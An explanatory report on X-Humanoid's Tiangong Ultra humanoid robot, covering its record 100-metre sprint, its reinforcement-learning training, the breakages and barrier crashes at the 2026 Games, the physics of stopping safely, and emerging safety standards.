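# From sprint record to reliable work: X-Humanoid's plans for the Tiangong Ultra robot

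## Who builds Tiangong Ultra, and what did Jack Guo say comes next?

Tiangong Ultra is an adult-size humanoid robot. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, also called X-Humanoid, develops it in Yizhuang, a high-tech zone in south-east Beijing. On 26 August 2026, Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. Jack Guo, the engineer who leads its development, then described the next aim to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters: "We want to turn high performance into high reliability and high usability."

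Guo, who is 34, also leads development of Tiangong Omni, a smaller robot that the center runs in 400-metre races. His first interview with foreign media appeared in Reuters' *After outrunning Usain Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (2026) on 10 September, fifteen days after the final. The opening line describes Guo "a week after" the race, probably because the visit took place before publication; the photographs of him among his robots are dated 4 September. On the ninth floor of the center's building, Baptista saw Ultra and Omni robots hanging in metal frames while engineers repaired and tested machines around them.

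Guo said the immediate challenge is to make the robot's body and movement control stable and reliable enough for everyday use. He expects the AI that would let a robot carry out complex tasks on its own to take longer. He likened today's humanoids to the earliest cars, and said engineers must make the robots controllable before they can pair reliable bodies with smarter AI "brains".

The comparison works well for the order of the steps, but less well for how useful the early steps are. A controllable early car could be useful at once because its driver supplied all the judgement. A humanoid with a dependable body but no capable brain needs either a very fixed task or a person at the controls. X-Humanoid already offers remote control on Tianyi 2.0, its two-armed robot on wheels. In a July 2025 brochure, it describes how an operator can control the robot's base and arms through a virtual-reality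 headset or a control cabin, and can take charge of several robots.

Baptista's article gives no target for either of Guo's aims, such as a failure rate, a number of working hours or a date. In OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University, described a more specific test, which is whether humanoids work autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and generate real economic value. A robot would need more than a stable body to pass that test, since working alone for hours also requires it to cope when something is out of place.

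The aim of usability also predates the record. According to Gasgoo's *Beijing Humanoid Completes First Round of Market Financing Exceeding 700 Million Yuan*, the funding round the center closed in February 2026 was meant to move its robots toward "full autonomy and greater usability". The center released a new robot that month, and Pieter Werner's *X-Humanoid Introduces Tien Kung 3.0* lists usability among the robot's design goals ("Tien Kung" is another spelling of Tiangong). There, usability seems to mean largely ease of use for the customer's engineers. According to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026), the robot comes with open hardware and software interfaces, complete documentation and a "low-code" kit, which lets people assemble programs with little hand-written code. Guo may have meant something broader, such as a robot that factory staff can run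 without an engineer beside it, but Baptista does not quote him on the point.

### The center and its owners

Makers of complete robots, suppliers of core components and developers of large AI models set up the center together in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023). Its task was to build hardware and software "parent platforms" (common designs that other firms could develop further) and to work on industry-wide problems, including control systems and an open-source operating system.

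Accounts of the center's ownership differ slightly. Gasgoo names five founders: the machinery group Jingcheng Machinery Electric, the electronics company Xiaomi, the robot maker UBTech, E-Town Robotics and Shoucheng Capital. (E-Town is the English name for Yizhuang.) Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids* (2026) lists Beijing Yizhuang Investment Holdings as a founder alongside Jingcheng, Xiaomi and UBTech, and says a Yizhuang robotics company joined later, when the center raised its capital to 350 million yuan (about 45 million euros). Il Foglio calls the center a state-owned enterprise, while Baptista says it has both state-owned and private investors. The center's brochure names UBTech, Jingcheng, Xiaomi's robotics company and the Yizhuang robotics company among its shareholders but doesn't give their stakes, so "mixed ownership" is the safer description.

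The center raised more state money in February 2026, in a funding round of over 700 million yuan, or about $100 million. Caixin's *Beijing Humanoid Robotics Hub Raises $100 Million in First Funding Round* (2026) lists state-backed funds among the investors, along with the internet company Baidu and Kyland Technology, which supplies industrial networks. Unlike an ordinary start-up, the center also has official standing. Since October 2024 it has held the title of National-Local Joint Embodied Intelligent Robot Innovation Center. "Embodied" intelligence is the usual Chinese term for AI that acts through a physical body.

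The center develops hardware, movement software and AI for the wider industry, and also sells its own robots. It publishes RoboMIND, a collection of recordings of robots handling objects that other groups can use to train their own systems. The brochure describes 107,000 recorded movements across 479 tasks. It claims that the collection had been downloaded nearly 30,000 times by July 2025 and that more than a hundred universities, companies and institutes use it. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that universities, research institutes and start-ups can have prototypes and small batches made at the center's pilot plant, which started up on 29 January 2026.

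The center and UBTech jointly launched a research version of Tiangong in March 2025. Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH's full-size research-grade humanoid robot to hit market in Q2* (2025) gave a starting price of 299,000 yuan, a little over $41,000, and named universities and research institutions as the market. UBTech owns shares in the center, helps sell one of the center's robots, and also makes its own. This arrangement makes sense if the center's main product is a base for other people's research, but becomes more awkward if its finished robots start to compete with those of the firms it is supposed to help.

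X-Humanoid's commercial progress is hard to judge because it has not disclosed how many robots it has sold or put to commercial use. Baptista lists universities, research institutes and companies exploring industrial uses as customers, and mentions a trial with boxes at the Foton Cummins engine factory in Beijing. The closest figure is for production, with Beijing Daily reporting that the pilot plant had made 1,000 robots by its launch day. Those robots could be in university laboratories, in customers' test halls or still with the center. Sales to universities that study walking would also differ from sales to factories that need boxes moved every day.

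### The robots

The center calls its two-legged robots Tiangong and a wheeled one Tianyi. The sources for their sizes vary in quality. The brochure gives sizes for Tiangong 2.0 and Tianyi 2.0. Humanoid Guide's *Welcome, Tien Kung 3.0 Humanoid Robot!*, an entry in an online directory, gives figures for Tiangong 3.0, released in February 2026, but the directory has not verified them. Ultra's height comes from a summary that Caixin labels as AI-generated. The only indication of Omni's size is its racing class. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* lists it as the winner of the 400 metres for small robots.

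| Robot | Height | Weight | Moves on | Purpose | Source and date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra | about 1.8 m | 75 kg | two legs | pushing the limits of humanoid movement; racing | height: Caixin, February 2026; weight: Baptista, September 2026 |
| Tiangong Omni | smaller than Ultra | no figure | two legs | 400-metre races; tests of movement | Baptista, September 2026 |
| Tiangong 2.0 | 173 cm | 73 kg | two legs | general-purpose base for developers | X-Humanoid, July 2025 |
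| Tiangong 3.0 | 169 cm | 62 kg | two legs | general-purpose base for industry, services and specialised work | Humanoid Guide, undated |
| Tianyi 2.0 | 130 to 165 cm | 88.5 kg | wheels | reception, guided tours, inspection patrols, moving goods | X-Humanoid, July 2025 |

The dates matter because the center changes its robots without renaming them. A Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres at the 2025 Games in 21.50 seconds, well over twice the 2026 time, so a weight or speed from 2025 may not describe the robot that ran in 2026.

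Tiangong Ultra is the sprinter, while a different robot, Tianyi 2.0, lifted boxes onto shelves at the Foton Cummins factory. Tianyi 2.0 stands on a wheeled base, so it does not have to balance on two feet. Guo's team began Ultra as an experiment in how far humanoid movement could go, and did not design it for factory work or, originally, for racing. Guo thinks Ultra could eventually do outdoor inspection or emergency rescue, but he expects smaller humanoids to be put to work earlier.

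### Movement control and the "brain"

A humanoid on two legs is always close to falling over, so a computer has to read its sensors and correct its joints many times a second, much faster than a person with a joystick could. The program that does this is called a motion-control policy. It typically takes in the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt and rotation of the trunk, and a command such as "run forward at this speed". It outputs a target angle for each joint, and simpler controllers in the motors turn the difference between the target and the actual angle into force.

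Policies for walking robots commonly make about fifty such decisions a second. At that rate, a robot that runs 100 metres in 8.64 seconds travels an average of about 23 centimetres between decisions. Ultra came to the Games with three running strategies, each a policy of this general kind. Baptista says they adjust joints and balance continuously, without an operator directing every step.

Engineers used to write much of this behaviour by hand. Today they more often train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The policy is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and at the start its movements are useless. After each small step of time the training program gives it a score, the reward. For a runner, the reward might go up with forward speed and down with a fall, wasted energy or a violent jerk of a joint. Training adjusts the network so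 as to raise the expected total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes distant rewards count a little less than near ones. Because later rewards still count, a lunge that gains speed now and causes a fall half a second later scores badly overall.

The choice of reward affects reliability because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the total reward. If engineers reward speed and ignore joint wear, they may get a policy that is fast but hard on the machine, which they will discover when parts break. Baptista does not name the training method behind Ultra's strategies or say what it rewarded, so it is unclear whether this happened with Ultra.

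He does say that the training took place in simulation. A simulator is a program that calculates how a virtual copy of the robot would move under the laws of physics. It can run thousands of copies at once, faster than real time, and their falls cause no damage. A physical robot would need repairs long before it had fallen often enough to learn to run.

Problems arise when engineers load the policy onto a real robot, a step called simulation-to-real transfer. Real motors heat up and weaken, metal flexes, the ground is never quite uniform, and two robots from the same line differ slightly. A policy can depend on details that are true only in the simulator. Engineers usually address this by randomly varying the simulation during training, for example with a heavier trunk, a weaker motor or a slippery floor, so that only behaviour that works across all the variations scores well. This reduces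 the mismatch between simulation and reality but doesn't eliminate it, so physical tests are still necessary. Guo's team develops its software in an office next to the workshop, then tests it on the robots there.

A running policy can hold a speed and keep a robot upright, but it cannot plan a task, which may require recognizing that a box belongs on the upper shelf or that someone has already moved it. Chinese robotics companies name the systems for planning and movement after parts of the human brain. The "brain" (*danao*) interprets instructions and plans the task. The "cerebellum" (*xiaonao*), named after the region that coordinates movement and balance in people, carries out the plan.

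X-Humanoid builds both into Huisi Kaiwu, its software platform, which it intends for robots of many makes, including wheeled robots and single arms. According to its brochure, the brain part handles conversation, spatial perception, planning, memory and learning from mistakes. If told to tidy a shelf, it would identify the objects, decide on an order and call up one skill after another. The cerebellum part contains those skills in two groups, one for whole-body control and steady walking and the other for grasping and coordinating two arms.

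Guo's sequence mostly follows this division, with the body and its movement control now and the brain later. Grasping is harder to place. The center groups it with walking under the cerebellum, but training a policy to run well does not teach it to pick up an unfamiliar object, and most of the factory and warehouse work people have in mind for humanoids consists of handling things. Baptista does not make clear whether Guo counts hand skills as part of the immediate work on movement or as part of the AI that will take longer.

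## How did Ultra get down to 8.64 seconds, and what broke on the way?

Ultra's first big win was a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Yizhuang on 19 April 2025, which it finished in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. It fell once, and its team changed the battery three times, but it was the only one of 21 robots to finish within the limit of 3 hours and 10 minutes. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025), it weighed about 55 kg at the time, ran the race at 7 to 8 km/h and had a top speed of 12 km/h. Lam (2025), in *'Tiangong Ultra' robot claims victory in world's first humanoid half-marathon*, gives a steady pace of 10 km/h, but at that pace the race would have taken just over two hours. Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, credited the win to the robot's long legs and an algorithm that imitates how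 people run marathons.

### The 2025 sprint and the 0.8 factor

In August 2025, Ultra won the 100 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games with an official time of 21.50 seconds. The final had two Ultras, which ran on their own, and two H1 robots from the Chinese company Unitree, which people steered by remote control. Huanqiu's *人形机器人,更快更高更强* ("Humanoid robots: faster, higher, stronger") reports that an H1 finished first, but Ultra won because the rules multiplied its time by 0.8. Ultra looks like the fastest robot in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025), which lists 21.50 seconds for the winning Ultra and 22.08 and 24.53 for the H1s.

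The official rulebook, the World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee's *2025世界人形机器人运动会 比赛规则* (2025), settles what kind of time 21.50 seconds is. A remote-controlled robot's time counted in full, a fully autonomous robot's time counted at 0.8, and the product was the final result. Ultra's time on the clock was therefore

21.50 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 26.9 seconds,

which means that both H1s finished ahead of it. By the clock, Ultra cut its time by about two-thirds over the following year. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives the best time of the 2025 Games as "over 12 seconds". That is probably a mistake, since Yu reports that the H1s needed nearly 20 seconds in the semi-finals.

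"Fully autonomous" had a narrow meaning under these rules. An operator gave the start command, and the robot then had to complete the race by itself. If it fell, its team could ask the referee for permission to stand it up again while the clock ran. Yu says Ultra found its way with a vision system and lane-keeping technology from research on self-driving vehicles. A representative of the center told Huanqiu that a remote-controlled robot relies on a human brain to see, choose a path and help it balance, while an autonomous one has to do all of this alone. That is a real difference, but running in a straight, empty lane still requires far fewer decisions than working in a factory would.

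In April 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced that the 100 metres would be fully autonomous that year. With no remote-controlled rivals, there was no reason to discount the autonomous robots' times, so 8.64 seconds is very probably Ultra's unadjusted time.

Ultra ran the half-marathon again on 19 April 2026. Li, Tao and Chen (2026) reported that it finished in 1 hour and 15 minutes with no human intervention, less than half its time the year before. The winner, a robot called Lightning from the phone maker Honor, took 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Lightning later became Ultra's main rival in the sprint.

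| Date | Race | Ultra's time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2025 | half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 2.2 m/s |
| 17 August 2025 | 100 m final | about 26.9 s (21.50 s after the 0.8 factor) | 3.7 m/s |
| 19 April 2026 | half-marathon | 1 h 15 min | 4.7 m/s |
| 22 August 2026 | 100 m preliminary | 9.39 s | 10.6 m/s |
| 23 August 2026 | 400 m final, large robots | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s |
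| 25 August 2026 | 100 m semifinal | 8.86 s | 11.3 m/s |
| 26 August 2026 | 100 m final | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |

Ultra was about 20 kg heavier in the last of these races than in the first, so the center had evidently changed the body as well as the software. The race times alone can't show how much each change contributed.

Omni and Ultra both won 400-metre finals on the same day, although Baptista describes Omni as the model for that distance. Omni took the small-robot final in 45.66 seconds and Ultra took the large-robot final in 38.15, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reported that all three of Ultra's opponents were Lightning robots from different teams, and that the closest finished in 39.45 seconds.

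### How engineers train a humanoid to sprint

*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Noetix Robotics, another Beijing company, describes sprint training in detail for a different robot. That humanoid is 1.8 metres tall, like Ultra, and ran 100 metres in 14 seconds. The numbers below are for that robot, though the general method is common.

The policy controls 17 joints and makes the usual fifty decisions a second. It receives the joint and trunk readings, the commanded speed and its own previous output. It works from the last ten sets of readings, which cover a fifth of a second. No reading gives the robot's forward speed, so the policy has to infer it from the recent pattern of movement.

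The reward at each step has the form

reward = 0.8 × (task + limits) + 0.2 × style.

The task term increases as the robot more closely matches the commanded speed and direction. The limits term subtracts points for strained joints, excessive motor force, jerky commands and wasted energy. For the style term, the team adapted 268 seconds of recorded human movement to the robot's body and trained additional neural networks to distinguish the recordings from the robot's motion. The style term increases as the robot's motion more closely resembles the recordings.

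Getting the direction part of the reward right took some care. The usual approach is to reward a robot for turning at the commanded rate, but above about 4 metres per second the trunk twists back and forth with every stride, and that reward penalises a movement the robot needs in order to run. Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction of travel instead. If θ is the angle between the actual and the desired direction, and e = 1 − cos θ, the reward is

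exp(−e / 0.49) − 0.1e.

This gives about 0.97 for an error of 10 degrees and about 0.03 for an error of 90 degrees. Given the same command in simulation at 6.5 metres per second, a policy trained with the new reward ran in a circle with a radius of 24 metres, compared with 147 metres for one trained with the usual reward.

The team trained 32,768 virtual robots at once on eight graphics cards. Each attempt lasted up to 20 seconds, and the 10,000 training rounds took about 15 hours. The team randomly varied the ground friction, the robot's mass and balance, and the motors' behaviour.

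The team then ran the policy in a second simulator, with the same control software as the physical robot, and loaded it onto the robot without further training. For the timed 100 metres, they used a version of the robot that weighed 60 kg instead of 70.

At the highest speed tested on hardware, the hips and knees were using about 99% of their maximum torque (turning force), which left very little for recovering from a stumble. In simulation, the robot recovered from every shove at 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 56% of the backward shoves and 72% of the sideways ones. So on a given body, a faster policy can be less reliable. Stronger motors would restore some of the margin but would also tend to add weight.

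Another difficulty is the shortage of fast human movement to copy. *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used clips of people walking, jogging and running at no more than 3.4 metres per second. It trained one network to extend the rhythm of these movements to higher speeds, and a second to add small corrections that kept the robot stable. With both networks, a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, reached 6 metres per second. Ultra's reported top speed of over 17 metres per second is faster than any human has run, so its engineers had no human example to copy at that speed.

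### What the center has disclosed about its own training

The center's published figures are for the half-marathon. In *加速奔跑的,不只是机器人* ("It is not only the robots that are speeding up"), Xu Zhiyuan, who heads the center's motion-control department, told Wang (2026) that more than ten thousand virtual robots had run for a combined 27,300 hours (just over three years) in simulation, over 100,000 rounds of training. He also said the team had upgraded the robot's computing power, algorithms and response speed, because a robot running fast has little time to perceive and decide.

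Public training code for Tiangong robots also follows the general method. UBTech's *Gait Training and Deployment Guide* describes TienKung-Lab, a codebase that rewards policies for human-like motion and a regular stepping rhythm, and can test them in a second simulator. According to Beihang University's *Beihang robot successfully completes 2026 Humanoid Robot Half Marathon* (2026), a student team used this framework and data from human runners to prepare a 2026 model of Ultra for the half-marathon. Guo's team may have trained its sprint policies similarly, but this isn't direct evidence that it did.

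Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the center, told Global Times that his team designed Omni to swing its arms as a person does. After repeated training with rewards in simulation, it instead ran with its hands held up near its face. Han explained that fast arm swings put a heavy load on the shoulders, which heat up and use energy the robot needs to finish 400 metres. If he is right about the cause, the training must have penalised shoulder load or energy use in some way, so the center was already training for more than speed, at least for Omni.

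### Three policies in five days

Guo's team brought three policies to the 2026 Games. One was already proven, and the other two were faster in theory but less tested. Ultra used a different policy in each round. Baptista does not give the order, but Ultra's times dropped over the rounds, which would fit a move from the proven policy to the less tested ones.

Ultra is a robot model that several teams entered, so the times may come from different machines, or even different teams. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) credits the 9.39-second run to a team called Tianzhuo, while Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) says Ultras from Team Tianjiao won both gold and silver in the final. In the preliminaries, other teams' Tiangong robots ran 9.34 and 9.32 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot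 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). The drop from 9.39 to 8.64 seconds therefore shows how quickly the software improved, but not that one robot survived three races at full speed.

Ultra's weak point was the start. After the preliminary, Guo Yijie, whom Global Times describes as an engineer at X-Humanoid, said the robot started and accelerated more slowly than Lightning but had a higher top speed. Baptista reports that the weight of Ultra's legs held back its early acceleration. A heavier leg takes more torque to swing forward, and a runner leaving the line has to swing its legs faster with each step. Once past about 10 metres per second, Ultra could keep gaining speed and overtake.

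Jack Guo estimated that by the semifinal the team had cut the robot's starting response time by roughly half a second. Ultra's time fell by 0.53 seconds between the preliminary and the semifinal. If the team made that saving between the two rounds, the quicker start could explain nearly all of the improvement, and the new policy may have added little speed. Baptista does not report what the team changed. Under the 2025 rules an operator gave the command to start, so if the 2026 races began the same way, part of the delay may have come from the operator.

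Ultra was only slightly ahead after the semifinal, since Lightning ran 8.94 seconds on the same day. The team then focused on speed, and Ultra ran the final 0.22 seconds faster than the semifinal. Baptista attributes Ultra's more decisive overtaking in the final to a faster reaction and late acceleration. Guo said he relaxed only once the robot had started smoothly and passed 50 metres.

Ultra averaged 100 ÷ 8.64 ≈ 11.6 metres per second in the final, or about 42 km/h. Baptista says it can exceed 17 metres per second, or 61 km/h, which is almost 50% faster. Both figures can be correct because the average includes the time spent accelerating. If a robot gained speed evenly from rest for t seconds and then held 17 metres per second to the line, it would cover 17 × (8.64 − t/2) metres. Setting that equal to 100 gives t ≈ 5.5 seconds, so the robot would reach full speed after about 47 metres.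 Ultra did not accelerate this evenly, and Baptista does not say that it reached 17 metres per second in the final, so the calculation shows only that such a speed was possible within the time.

### How far the comparison with Usain Bolt goes

Ultra covered the distance faster than Bolt did, but the result is not a record in the same sense. After the preliminary, Carveth pointed out in *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* that no outside body had certified the time, and that the organisation that sanctions the Games was created through the Games themselves.

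The conditions also differ from those of a human race. Under the 2025 rules, the clock stopped when the torso reached the line, as in human athletics, but the robots started standing up. A robot could leave its lane without penalty unless it got in another's way, whereas a human sprinter would risk disqualification. Ultra ran indoors, with no wind, and its team could repair it overnight or bring out a spare.

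Xinhua reported that the robots in the final collapsed one after another once they had crossed the finish line, and that some were carried off on stretchers. The race timed a single 100-metre run and did not require the robots to be able to run again.

### What broke

The worst breakages came early in development. "Legs broke, waists broke," Guo told Baptista. At the Games, engineers went back to their test site between rounds to test the faster policies harder and adjust the navigation and running controls. They worked through several nights, sometimes into the next day. Robots stumbled, lost their balance and crashed. Teams brought out backup machines while repair crews worked on the damaged ones.

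Baptista doesn't say how many runs, falls or repairs there were, so Ultra's failure rate is unknown. It's also unclear how much of the damage came from weak parts and how much from deliberately testing at the limit. Engineers expect to break things when they look for a machine's top speed. It would be more worrying for Guo's new aim if legs also broke at the speeds a working robot would use.

The sprint is also a poor test for overheating, a common fault. Han said that the hip joints can heat up over long periods of running, as in a half-marathon, but that hip overload is much less of a concern over 100 or 400 metres. The Beihang students dealt with overheating motors and an unstable gait when they ran their Ultra in the 2026 half-marathon. A robot working a shift would face problems closer to those of a half-marathon than a sprint.

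Two other difficulties are more directly relevant to everyday reliability. One is that the robots differed from one another, which Baptista says caused problems for the team. A racing team can adjust its software to suit one robot and save its best robot for the final, but a factory with fifty robots would need the same software to work on all of them, including after a repair.

The other came on the morning of the final, while the team was still testing a newly trained running program. It worked repeatedly in trials but failed on the competition track. Baptista does not give the cause, which could have been the surface, the navigation or a difference between machines. Several good runs in one place had not been enough to predict how the robot would perform in another, even though the task in both was to run in a straight line.

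## Why can Ultra not stop safely, and what would fix it?

An Ultra ran into the padded barrier beyond the finish line in every round of the 100 metres. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that most of the robots in the opening heats hit it too, and that one caught fire. Global Times reported that one Ultra lost its balance and crashed hard just after running 9.39 seconds. Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano reported for Reuters that Ultra struck the mat and collapsed in the semifinal, and a small fire appeared in its torso. The champion was among several robots that hit the barrier in the final. Sparks flew from some of them, and OPB describes staff spraying the fallen machines with fire extinguishers. Almost all the runners left on stretchers. None of these reports gives the cause of the fires.

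Chen Bin, who manages the athletics events, told Beijing News in *解码机器人赛跑* ("Decoding the robot races", 2026) that operators had followed their robots down the track with remote controls in 2025. The 2026 robots were too fast for that, so referees used an intercom to tell operators to stop them remotely. A person therefore still gave both the start and stop commands. Expecting trouble, the organisers also put cushioning pads at the end of the 100-metre track.

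Baptista says the mat sat beyond a "short run-off area", but gives no length. X-Humanoid blames this layout. One of its researchers told Yicai, in *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面* ("Faster than Bolt over 100 metres, but no escape from the crashes", 2026), that the barrier protecting spectators stood too close to the line for the robots to slow down. The researcher said the team can get the robot to slow down and stay on its feet in training.

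### How much room Ultra needs

At 75 kg and its reported top speed of 17 metres per second, Ultra has a kinetic energy of

½ × 75 × 17² ≈ 10,800 joules,

which is what it would have after falling from a height of nearly 15 metres. If a barrier stopped it within half a metre, the average deceleration would be about 29 times gravity, so it is no surprise that parts broke. Ultra may have been going more slowly when it hit the mat. At 11.6 metres per second, its average speed in the final, it would have had a little under half as much energy.

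A robot's stopping distance is v² ÷ 2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. The table assumes steady braking on level ground and leaves out any delay before braking starts.

| Speed | Kinetic energy at 75 kg | Distance to stop at 2.5 m/s² | Distance to stop at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s (slow walk) | 9 J | 5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 1 m/s (walk) | 38 J | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 11.6 m/s (average in the final) | 5,000 J | 27 m | 13 m |
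| 17 m/s (reported top speed) | 10,800 J | 58 m | 29 m |

If Ultra brakes at five metres per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity, it takes 3.4 seconds to stop from top speed. Every tenth of a second of delay before braking adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance.

人民網日本語版's *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026) ("An expert explains the humanoid 100 metres: why do they always hit the wall?"), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, attributes much of the problem to delay. It says that a robot starts to brake only once its sensors have found the finish line, by which time the wall is right in front of it. But X-Humanoid's Han Gang told Beijing News that the robots located themselves to within centimetres, using a scanner on their heads and a three-dimensional map of the hall made beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the article's explanation,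 because a robot with such a map could start braking at the line without having to recognise it.

Ultra would still need the distance to stop, and its team had no reason to make it brake earlier because, according to People's Daily Online, hitting the wall after the finish line did not affect a robot's place.

X-Humanoid's explanation for the crashes is plausible. Even a robot decelerating at 1 g, which would take excellent grip, would need nearly 15 metres to stop from 17 metres per second. If the run-off was shorter than that, no software could have prevented an impact at that speed. The claim about training is harder to assess because the researcher gave no speed, distance or number of attempts.

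### Why it cannot simply brake harder

Grip sets the upper limit on how quickly Ultra can slow down. To slow down at 5 metres per second squared, its feet have to push forwards on the ground with a force of about half its weight without slipping. Rubber usually grips a dry track well enough for this, but it may slip on a dusty or oily floor.

A running robot also spends part of each stride in the air, where it can't brake. If one foot or the other is on the ground 40% of the time, the robot has to brake at 12.5 metres per second squared during each contact to average 5 overall. Its legs also have to support two and a half times its weight during those contacts, since nothing supports it in between. The feet need no more grip, because the braking and supporting forces grow in proportion, but the load on the joints is far higher.

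Braking could also pitch Ultra over. The ground pushes backwards on its feet, well below the center of mass, which tips the body forwards. As a rough estimate, if Ultra were a uniform rod 1.8 metres tall and braked at 5 metres per second squared with its feet directly beneath it, it would rotate by about 43 degrees in the first 0.3 seconds.

To avoid this, the robot has to put its feet down ahead of its body, so that the combined push from the ground passes through the center of mass. The line from the feet to the center of mass then has to lean back by an angle θ, where

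tan θ = a ÷ g = 5 ÷ 9.81, so θ ≈ 27°.

A sprinting robot leans forwards, according to People's Daily Online, so to stop it has to change posture over several strides while travelling at full speed. The article says control software usually puts balance ahead of slowing down because an abrupt stop would send the robot face first into the ground.

The joints may also have little strength to spare, as the Tsinghua and Noetix robot's joints did at its highest tested speed. At the start of a stop from 17 metres per second, Ultra's joints would have to absorb up to about 6.4 kilowatts. Heat is probably a smaller problem for a single stop. All 10,800 joules would warm 5 kg of copper windings by less than 6°C, although the heavy currents needed for braking would add to this, as would repeated stops.

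### What Guo's three changes would solve

Jack Guo told Baptista that future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture. Baptista reports no target weight, stopping distance or date for those versions.

A lighter robot would do less damage when it hit something. At 60 kg, Ultra would have about 8,700 joules of kinetic energy at top speed, a fifth less than now. It would still need the same distance to stop at a given deceleration, because stopping distance (v² ÷ 2a) does not depend on mass. It would stop sooner only if its motors kept their strength and could brake the smaller mass harder. The team might also use the lower weight to run faster, and a 60 kg robot at 19 metres per second has as much energy as a 75 kg robot at 17. Reducing speed is more effective than reducing weight, because a fifth less speed means 36% less energy.

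Braking harder, at 8 metres per second squared, would stop Ultra from top speed in 18 metres instead of 29. But the robot would have to lean back by about 39 degrees, and its feet would need enough grip to withstand a horizontal force of more than 80% of its weight. That leaves little margin if one foot lands on a smooth patch, so harder braking could cause more falls.

"Safer posture" could mean two things, and Baptista does not say which Guo meant. One is a posture for braking, with the body low and the feet well forward. X-Humanoid has some experience with low postures. Han told Beijing News that Omni learned in simulation to take bends with its center of mass very low and its knees close to the ground. A crouching robot is less likely to pitch over, but its bent knees need more torque to carry the same weight.

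The other is a posture for falling, such as tucking in the head and arms. This would protect the robot and perhaps anyone it hit, but it wouldn't stop the robot quickly. If the friction between its shell and the track equalled half its weight, it would slide for about 29 metres, the same distance it needs to stop on its feet.

For racing, the simplest fix would be a longer run-off and a program that starts braking at the finish line, neither of which would require a new robot. Guo's changes matter more if Ultra ever has to run where there is no mat.

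### Why cutting the power makes a balancing robot fall

Most industrial machines have an emergency stop that cuts the power, since this usually brings them to rest. A two-legged robot falls over without power because its motors keep it upright.

A fall can be dangerous even when Ultra is standing still. If its center of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases up to about 660 joules, nearly 18 times its kinetic energy when walking at 1 metre per second. If it toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. In practice the knees would probably buckle, making the fall slower and less predictable. Ultra could hit anyone within about 1.8 metres, including a person who had just pressed the button to help a trapped colleague. Brakes that locked the joints when the power failed would keep the knees from buckling, but a robot locked in mid-stride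 would still topple.

Agility Robotics, an American company, has dealt with this in stages on Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. By Digit's third generation, its only such safety function was a remote emergency stop (Agility Robotics, *Built for the Real World*). The company later added a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling (heise, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*) and then cuts the power (Automation World, *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*).

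This kind of stop works only if the motors, sensors, battery and balance software still work. If one of them has failed, which may be why someone pressed the button, the robot may fall anyway. The safest time to act is therefore before an emergency. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes how Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, moves away, stops or sits down when it detects people. A robot that is already sitting falls a much shorter distance if it loses power. Tangermann's evidence is a promotional video and the company's statements, so it's unclear how often Digit 5 fails to detect someone.

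### The safety standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. ISO explained in its proposal that existing standards were not enough because the one for driverless trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

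As of June 2026, ISO listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation. It still needed a wider vote and final approval before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

The draft would leave out several of the uses Guo has in mind. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not apply to a small humanoid serving customers in a shop. It often would not cover emergency rescue either. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part, on fitting robots into particular workplaces, is to follow.

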